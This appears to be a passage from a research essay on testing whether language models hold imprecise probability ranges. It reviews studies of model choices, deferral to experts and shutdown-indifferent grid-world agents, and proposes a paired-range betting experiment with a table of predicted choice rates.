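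Chawla and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which each choice follows one of several rankings. Fitting Qwen 2.5 14B's choices required the equivalent of about 4.5 equally common rankings for half-lives and three for city populations. An agent that picked a different member of its credal set each time would produce such a mixture, but so would an agent that formed a new precise opinion in each run. For both Gemma models, a single ranking fit the factual choices as well as the method could, even though those choices had also broken the rule, so this kind of inconsistency need not come from several coherent opinions.

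Economists' standard tests can miss incomparability. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), twelve models chose between investments by producing a single token, such as "A" or "B". Completeness in economics normally means that the chooser can rank any two options, but the paper's "completeness" index is the probability that this token names one of the options. A model that picked A or B at random would therefore get a perfect score. Buchanan and Foster also found that moving an option, or adding a clearly worse one, changed how strongly models favoured the others. These shifts affected their choices mainly when two options were close in value, as they are in a sweetening test.

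### Bonuses, prices and paid help

No published study appears to have run a sweetening test on a model's own uncertain beliefs. The idea does matter in research on agents that do not resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained reinforcement-learning agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between histories of different lengths. They measured success by how evenly an agent spread its choices over the available lengths, using

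$$-\sum_{l}\Pr(l)\log_2\Pr(l).$$

With two lengths, an even split gives the highest possible score of 1. But an agent that valued both lengths equally could also split its choices evenly, so it would take a sweetening test to distinguish that agent from one with incomplete preferences. The agents were not language models, and the work concerns their preferences rather than their beliefs.

*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment in which people chose one or more items from each menu. Participants who chose everything on the menu that counted received an item at random and kept all their money. Those who chose only some of the items, and later wanted one they had left out, lost part of their money. The penalty discourages people from ruling out options carelessly. It would deter a model less if the model made its two choices in separate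 conversations, because it would not remember what it had ruled out.

The evidence on prices concerns ordinary goods. Tak and colleagues asked models for the most they would pay for a consumer product and the least they would accept to sell it. With neutral prompts, every model tested set a lower price for selling than for buying. People typically do the opposite, and an agent would also do so if it traded only when it was better off under every probability in its credal set. Tak and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to quote "fair" prices when selling. This habit could hide a gap between buying and selling prices caused by imprecise credences, so a researcher would have to subtract the gap the same model showed for a ticket on a fair coin.

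Deferral has received more attention. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the optimal rule for an agent with a single credence, which is to hand over the decision when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the penalty for asking. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, the expert is right 80 per cent of the time and the penalty for asking is 0.4 points, so that asking is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. An agent that gives its own answer a probability of 0.5 should not ask, but a maximin agent with a range of 0.3 to 0.7 should, because its own answer is worth 0.3 points at worst.

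In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) offered seven open models a choice of this kind on 2,291 multiple-choice questions, varying the expert's stated accuracy and the penalty for waiting for a reply. All seven models asked for help more often when their confidence, measured separately, was lower. But they barely responded to the terms of the offer. When there was no penalty and the expert's accuracy rose from 60 to 95 per cent, an agent that maximised its expected score would have asked 42 to 72 percentage points more often, depending on the model. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.

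When the penalty for asking the expert was highest, asking was a mistake whatever the model believed, because even a correct answer from the expert left the model with −0.5 points or less, while its own answer earned 0 or 1. The seven models still asked between 20.8 and 94.1 per cent of the time. In a larger group of 46 models, 16 asked more than half the time at that penalty. Every decision rule for credal sets rules out asking in this case, so imprecise credences cannot explain it. In four of the seven models, raising the penalty from 0 to 0.1 points increased the rate of asking by at least 12 percentage points.

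The models chose badly partly because of arithmetic errors. In a purely numerical version, they read almost all the stated costs correctly but chose the better action only 58.5 to 69 per cent of the time. When the prompt gave the expected score of each action, this rose to between 83.4 and 99.7 per cent. The experiment used one confidence figure per question, so it cannot show whether the width of a range matters. A researcher could use the same design but also request a range, then check whether models ask more often about answers with wider ranges but the same midpoint. But if the test left out offers that were bound to lose points, researchers could easily take a habit of asking as evidence of imprecision.

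### A test with paired ranges

A test of stated ranges could combine these choices. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) contains prompts close to what this test would need. In one, the model must state the probability of an event, then choose between a flat fee and a larger payment that depends on the event. But the model gives a single number rather than a range, in the same reply as its decision.

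The researcher would first ask the model for probability ranges for many events, each in a separate conversation, then pair events whose ranges have the same midpoint but different widths. For example, the model might give a range of 0.48 to 0.52 that a large airport handles an even number of passengers tomorrow, and 0.3 to 0.7 that one unfamiliar candidate beats another for a seat on a village council. The model should also give both events in a pair about the same probability when the prompt asks for one number.

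In new conversations, the model would face three kinds of choice about each event X. Each ticket pays 100 points if it wins.

- **Known odds:** take a ticket on the event, or draw from an urn in which 40 of 100 balls win 100 points. Half the conversations offer a ticket on X and half a ticket on not-X.
- **Bonus:** choose between tickets on X and not-X, one of which pays an extra 20 or 45 points whether it wins or loses. The researcher adds the bonus to each ticket equally often.
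- **Paid deferral:** choose the ticket on X, choose the ticket on not-X, or pay 10 points to let a fair coin decide between them.

The table shows how often different agents would take the urn, the ticket with the bonus, and the coin. Each cell has two percentages, the first for the event with the narrow range and the second for the event with the wide range.

| Explanation | Urn | Bonus of 20 | Bonus of 45 | Paid coin |
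|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal set, maximin | 0, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 0, 100 |
| Credal set, picks an E-admissible option at random | 0, 50 | 100, 50 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| One probability, equal noise | 27, 27 | 88, 88 | 99, 99 | 16, 16 |
| One probability, twice the noise for the wide range | 27, 38 | 88, 73 | 99, 90 | 16, 23 |
| No stable belief about the event with the wide range | 0, 50 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 | 0, 0 |
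| Learned talk that does not affect choices | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| Learned avoidance of unfamiliar events | 0, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |

The noisy agents have a credence of 0.5 in both events and choose each option with probability proportional to $e^{V/10}$, where $V$ is its expected value in points. Doubling the noise replaces 10 with 20. The agent without a stable belief about the council seat acts on a probability of 0.2 for half of the wordings and 0.8 for the others. The agent that avoids unfamiliar events has a credence of 0.5 but treats any ticket on the council seat as worth 20 points less.

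Only the maximin agent will pay for the coin every time, because even after the fee, the coin has a better worst-case expected value than either ticket on the council seat. An agent that simply dislikes unfamiliar events gains nothing from the coin, because it still ends up with a ticket on the council seat. The two agents choose identically in the rest of the table, so the coin is needed to tell them apart.

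If an agent cannot compare the tickets and its range has a midpoint of 0.5 and a width of $w$, it will take the improved ticket every time only when the bonus exceeds $100w$ points, which is 40 for the council seat and 4 for the airport. A model whose stated range is 0.4 to 0.6 should therefore start doing so at about 20 points, and one whose stated range is 0.2 to 0.8 at about 60. Noise alone would not make this threshold follow the stated width. An unstable belief could still produce the 50 per cent figures at a bonus of 20, but the choices would then depend on the wording, and a bonus of 45 would not make the model take the improved ticket every time.

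The researcher should analyse the two sides of each bet separately, because the model may not be guided by the midpoint. Suppose the model's credence in X is exactly 0.4. With a bonus of 20 on the ticket for X, both tickets are worth 60, so the model might take either. With the bonus on the other ticket, it would take that one every time. Averaged over the two cases, it would choose the ticket with the bonus about 75 per cent of the time, which looks like noise or partial indecision even though the model has a single exact credence.

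Some of the choices should have obvious answers. An urn with only 20 winning balls is worse than a ticket on either event at any probability in its range, so a model that often chose it would be avoiding the events for some other reason. A coin that costs 110 points would leave the model with a loss even if its ticket won, so a model that used it would show the kind of habit that You and colleagues found. The prompts should also state the expected value of any option whose odds are known, to reduce arithmetic errors.

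With 100 conversations per choice, a true rate of 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 points, which is small enough to distinguish that rate from the 73 per cent expected from doubled noise. But 100 conversations about one council seat might all share the same quirk, so the test would need dozens of pairs. It would also help to state the range earlier in the same conversation in some runs. If the width of the range affected choices only in those runs, the model might be trying to act consistently with what it had said, and we could learn little about how it decides from the ranges it gave elsewhere.

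A maximin agent might also avoid the fee by randomising its choice between the tickets. With a bonus of 20, it would then split its choices evenly between the two tickets on the council seat, as an agent that picks at random would, but it would still choose the urn over a single ticket every time. But language models seem poor at deliberate randomisation. Dickerson and colleagues cite studies in which models failed to randomise their moves in games such as rock-paper-scissors.
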